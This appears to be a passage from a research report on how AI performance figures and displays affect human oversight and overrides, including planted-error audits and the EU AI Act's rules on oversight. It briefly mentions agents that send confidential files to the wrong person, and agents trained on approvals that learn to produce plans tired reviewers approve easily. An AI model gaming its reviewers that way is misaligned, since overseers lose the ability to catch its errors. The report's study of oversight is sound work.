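People who use agents regularly may rely more on their own experience than on any published score. The accuracy they observe can leave out the same harms as the stated accuracy. A customer who gets a correct reply may not notice that the agent checked out twice, and an office worker who gets a good report may never learn that the agent sent a confidential file to someone else.

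Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agent developers mostly measure success by results such as speed and accuracy, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. Agents often ask for permission before they act, and users who get many requests may stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem the paper calls "approval fatigue". The paper also cites a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's code was correct if it passed its tests, another case of a proxy replacing the real goal.

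Their position paper gives no figures for how often users approve or interrupt agents as they gain experience. The closest long-term evidence comes from the radiologists who rejected fewer of an AI's blood-clot findings over time, but they were reviewing scans, not giving an agent permission to act. Even if researchers had approval rates for agents, they would still need to know which approved steps were harmful.

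### Does leaving out a harm reduce overrides?

Success rates can leave out serious harms, and separate experiments show that high stated accuracies modestly reduce overrides. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether leaving a harm out of the figure makes people less likely to override the AI when that harm is about to happen. The evidence here therefore doesn't establish that narrow success rates make people override AI too little.

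A success rate that leaves out rule violations could plausibly make people too reluctant to stop an agent. Suppose an agent completes 95% of its tasks and breaks an important rule in 10% of those it completes. Someone who reads "95% success" as the chance that nothing will go wrong expects trouble in 5% of tasks, but the agent fails or breaks the rule in 14.5%. If either outcome is ten times as bad as a needless stop, they should stop the agent when the chance of trouble exceeds about 9%, so the misreading would lead them to let it continue.

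To test whether the choice of success criterion matters, researchers could have people supervise the same agent with different displays. One group would see that the agent completed 95% of tasks, and a second would also see that it completed 85.5% without breaking a rule. The second group might override more only because 85.5% is a lower number, so a third group should see "85.5% success" with no mention of rules. Researchers would need to count overrides of harmful and harmless actions separately. If mentioning the rules helped people stop more harmful actions without stopping more harmless ones, that would be strong evidence that the criterion matters.

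One could argue that narrow figures do no harm as long as users know what they cover, just as nurses know that a thermometer doesn't measure blood pressure. Evidence from Allegheny partly supports this argument. Many workers there knew that the tool predicted removal within two years, and they gave more weight to immediate danger when they disagreed with it. In *Better Together?* (2025), a later field experiment with a similar tool, child-protection workers knew what the tool predicted and what information it used. Their training included examples meant to keep them from deciding on the score alone.

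But knowing what a figure covers is often not enough. The hospital algorithm's developers knew that it predicted cost, and they, like much of the industry, thought cost was a good measure of health need. Labeling the figure "predicts cost" would have helped only someone who already suspected that the relationship between cost and need differed by race.

Users can know that a figure leaves out a harm without knowing how common the harm is. A user who learns that "95% success" doesn't account for broken rules still has to guess whether the agent breaks them in 1% of tasks or in half of them. She may be able to find out by watching the agent, but only if she can see the violations.

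Users also need the freedom to act on what they know. Several Allegheny workers thought managers monitored how often they overrode the mandatory label, and some said they occasionally went along with a high score against their own judgment. Kawakami and colleagues watched one worker change a recommendation to "investigate" because the score was high, though not high enough to make an investigation mandatory. The worker had earlier said the score had never changed a recommendation.

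## How should performance be shown to people who are expected to intervene?

A better display won't help much if workers feel they have to follow a high score. Where they are free to override, a good display should help them catch more of the AI's errors without rejecting much more of its correct advice. How much more is acceptable depends on how harmful it is to reject correct advice compared with missing an error.

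Researchers have measured both effects for only a few designs. The most promising ones show people which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong, or make them think before they see its answer. The evidence for these two approaches comes from short experiments, mostly with people who didn't do the task professionally.

### What to display

Showing how a system has performed where people use it can correct a misleading test result, but a local average gives no reason to treat one case differently from the next. A hospital that had displayed its own results for the Epic sepsis model would have shown doctors that about 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. The speed-dating experiments suggest that people would respond to such figures, since a better observed record made participants switch to the model's answers more often. The experiments didn't measure whether participants caught more errors.

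Accuracy by type of case does give such a reason. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong had 225 participants judge reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds, and told some of them how well the AI did on particular groups of cases. These descriptions could make people's decisions more accurate by helping them spot the AI's failures and rely on it more where it did well. That is close to the ideal result, although someone has to find the weak groups first.

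A designer could also list known failure conditions, such as fog or scarred lungs. But without error rates, the list could make people rely on the system more whether or not its accuracy justifies that, as the students in Dzindolet's study did once they knew why their aid made mistakes.

In 2020, Sendak and colleagues proposed putting much of this information on a one-page "model facts" label, using a sepsis model at Duke University's hospital as their example. Like the leaflet that comes with a medicine, the label covers what the model is for, how well it performed and where, and when not to use it. They didn't test whether reading the label changes how doctors override the model.

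| What the display adds | Tested on decisions? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Results from the place of use | Partly | A better record increases switching; error-catching not measured |
| Accuracy by type of case | Yes | Can improve decisions, partly by revealing errors |
| Known failure conditions | Partly | Explaining errors increased reliance, warranted or not |
| Rate of the specific harm feared | No | Unknown |
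| Model facts label | Not in the 2020 paper | Unknown |

The rate of the feared harm is the figure most relevant to the decision to intervene, so the lack of a test of displaying it is a serious gap. A designer who displays this rate should also show its uncertainty. "No severe failures in 1,000 trials" sounds like a guarantee, whereas "probably fewer than 3 in 1,000" is accurate and may keep people watching for failures.

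Showing more of how the AI reached its answer doesn't seem to be enough. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined separate assessments of the car's photographs and its specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments.

When the assessments agreed, people who could see them followed the advice more than people who couldn't, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing conflicting assessments didn't change people's decisions. By design, the AI was right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be correct.

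That arrangement makes the participants look a little worse than they were. In many real systems, agreement between separate sources is a good sign, and the participants may reasonably have assumed the same here. Their failure to use the conflicts is more worrying, because a reviewer should look harder at those cases. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and stating what a conflict means for the system's reliability. They haven't yet tested either idea.

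Reviewers of AI agents have a similar problem, because an agent's record of its steps can be very long. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they read the usual step-by-step record. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

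### When to show the AI's answer

Another approach changes when people see the information but not the information itself. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this by asking 199 people to lower the carbohydrates in pictured meals by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some people had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers call these designs cognitive forcing, because they push people to think for themselves.

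People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they liked the designs less. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability, since people prefer and trust designs that don't make them decide first. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so forcing may be least useful to the reviewers who most need it. Deciding first also didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound study when their AI began to fail.

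People who catch more of an AI's errors can also reject too much of its good advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems or estimated quantities in images with a language model's help. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that implied the solution without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally failed to help people rely on the model when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Some people also became more confident after making a poor choice.

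For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose showing people questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?" They also suggest letting people decide whether to see the AI's view at all. Both could plausibly slow down someone who approves steps by habit, but they are only proposals, and people might start clicking through a question that appears 50 times a day without considering it.

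Warnings that appear only when trust seems misplaced might avoid this. Okamura and Yamada tested such warnings in *Adaptive Trust Calibration for Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) with 116 people who used a simulated drone to look for potholes. Participants could leave an inspection to the drone or do it themselves, and the drone's reliability changed with the weather. If someone kept choosing automatic inspection when it was the worse option, the system treated this as overtrust and showed a cue to reconsider. These simple cues helped people correct their overtrust.

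This is one of the few designs that responds to what a person does. However, it needs a good estimate of how well both the person and the AI would do in current conditions. A simulator can supply that estimate, but a hospital would struggle to. The method also can't warn anyone about a failure that the system doesn't recognise, such as a confident wrong diagnosis on a clear scan. If a system did know that the person was better at a particular job, it could assign it to her.

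### Choosing what to disclose and what to automate

Agarwal and colleagues take roughly this approach in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the fact-checking study in which people overestimated the precision of their own information. They present a method for choosing which cases to automate and what to show people on the rest.

It starts with a calibrated AI that gives each statement a probability x of being true. V(x) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x. The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. To maximise accuracy, a designer should automate a case when

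V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and leave it to a person otherwise.

The shape of V also determines whether to show people the exact probability. Suppose 42 of 100 statements each have a 24% chance of being true and the other 58 each have an 81% chance. The study's estimates of V imply that people will classify about 76 statements correctly if they see those figures, and about 64 if they see only the average, 57%. When V is bowl-shaped, as it was here, showing exact figures works at least as well as showing averages. If confident predictions made people stop trying, V could have a different shape, and hiding some figures might help.

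The method is appealing because one experiment can be used to predict the results of many designs. In the first stage, 1,501 people each checked 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, with GPT-4o's probability on the screen. They could search the web, and they learned the right answer after each statement. They classified 73.5% correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI.

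Despite that similarity, people did much better than the AI when it gave a 50% probability, getting 62% right, but worse than the AI when the probability was below 33% or above 69%. In the second stage, about 2,000 new people tried five designs.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show the probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, hide the probability on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
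| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see no probability for the case | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were good but not perfect. People without case-by-case probabilities did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them. This overlap slightly violates the method's assumption that only the displayed probability affects how well people do.

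When people decided every case, showing them the AI's probability clearly helped. Three confidence levels worked as well as an exact figure, so designers can probably keep the display simple. Once the cases the AI was confident about were automated, showing the probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from not asking people about cases where they would have ignored good advice.

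This result is awkward for anyone relying on people to catch errors, because nobody reviews the automated cases. The experiment also counted all errors equally. Suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 pumps a 5% chance of being dangerous. Running them all automatically would be right 95% of the time and miss 50 dangerous pumps. An engineer who catches 60% of the dangerous pumps and needlessly stops 10% of the safe ones would be right only 88.5% of the time. But if a miss is ten times as bad as a needless stop, automation does as much harm as 500 needless stops, and the engineer reduces that to 295.

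The method allows for this, because the designer can replace accuracy with another measurable goal, such as one that gives more weight to missed dangers. A hospital or factory would then automate fewer of the cases that the AI classifies as safe. It would also have to know how often its staff catch errors at each level of AI confidence, which few organisations measure.

### How to tell whether oversight works

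Organisations usually know how often staff override an AI, but a low override rate can't show that oversight works. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations from an AI that is right 90% of the time. She catches 60% of its errors and rejects 1% of its correct recommendations. A year later, she overrides the AI about a third as often. The table shows two possible reasons.

| | AI accuracy | Errors caught | Right advice rejected | Overrides | Errors let through |
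|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90% | 60% | 1% | 69 | 40 |
| The AI improves | 98% | 60% | 1% | 22 | 8 |
| The reviewer stops looking closely | 90% | 15% | 0.8% | 22 | 85 |

A manager who saw only the 22 overrides could not tell these situations apart, even though more than ten times as many errors get through in one as in the other. The radiologists who rejected fewer of an AI's blood-clot findings over time could have been in either situation, or somewhere in between.

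High agreement is equally ambiguous. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied widely. Clinicians reading MRI scans, for example, tended to stick to their first answers, which limited how much the AI could help them.

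Asking reviewers whether they feel in control isn't a good substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes made errors that gave no sign of a problem. People were often highly confident while missing these silent errors. Many checked the work, but used general checks that could not have revealed the fault.

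A better method is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security has long done this by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of bags. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for people overseeing AI agents. Reviewers who miss an error would get a break, different duties or retraining. The organisation also needs to stop a planted error from taking effect if a reviewer approves it.

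A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If she catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50–70%. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. If they are easier to spot, or so frequent that people start looking for them, the measured rate will be too high.

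A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything, so the organisation should also check a sample of her overrides to see how many rejected correct advice. It should also check a random sample of the recommendations she accepted for errors that nobody thought to plant, though a small sample can miss rare ones.

Counting overrides of right and wrong advice separately would make it possible to judge a new display in the workplace. Workplace evidence would be valuable because controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

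Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that staff may change their behavior to suit the measure. A reviewer whose manager times her could leave each case open for longer without reading it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training staff with cases known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding doesn't harm their careers when managers count how many cases they process.

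If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train an AI agent on them, the agent may learn to produce plans that tired reviewers find easy to approve. Separately measuring how often reviewers catch errors would help developers judge whether to rely on approvals in this way.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to disclose performance figures and design for human oversight. High-risk systems include many used in areas such as hiring and medical devices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires instructions for the organisation using the system. These must state

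- the accuracy that users can expect and the metrics behind it
- known circumstances that may affect that accuracy
- known circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- performance for specific groups of people, "when appropriate".

The EU AI Act covers several of the proposals above. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must also declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. The Act's accompanying explanation, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* page, urges them to avoid misleading statements. But these provisions concern instructions to an organisation, so a hospital could receive a careful breakdown of the software's weaknesses while its radiologists still saw only "90%" on their screens.

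Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after developers have met the Act's other requirements.

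A declared accuracy figure doesn't necessarily measure any of those risks. The developers of the hospital algorithm that predicted cost could have declared a correct figure for how accurately it did so. Article 13 would require them to describe known circumstances that might lead to unfair treatment, but it doesn't explicitly require them to say how often it happens. Following the Act's separate risk management rules may uncover some of these problems, but overseers are still supposed to deal with whatever risks remain, and the accuracy figure may give them no information about how common those are.

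Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output and to remain aware of automation bias, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) explains. Awareness probably isn't enough, since teaching the students in Skitka's study about the bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on developers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. Even a well-designed warning can fail if the workplace allows only 20 seconds per case.

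None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The radiologist's software could therefore continue to display the 90% figure for years.

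The EU also lacks most of the technical standards that would give developers a recognised way to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers and regulators so still have time to agree on a test of oversight that checks how many errors people catch as well as whether the screen has an override button.

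A US federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required certified patient-record software to let users look up how its built-in prediction tools had performed in testing, including tests of fairness. The rule didn't require the software to display those results beside each alert. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing the look-up requirement.
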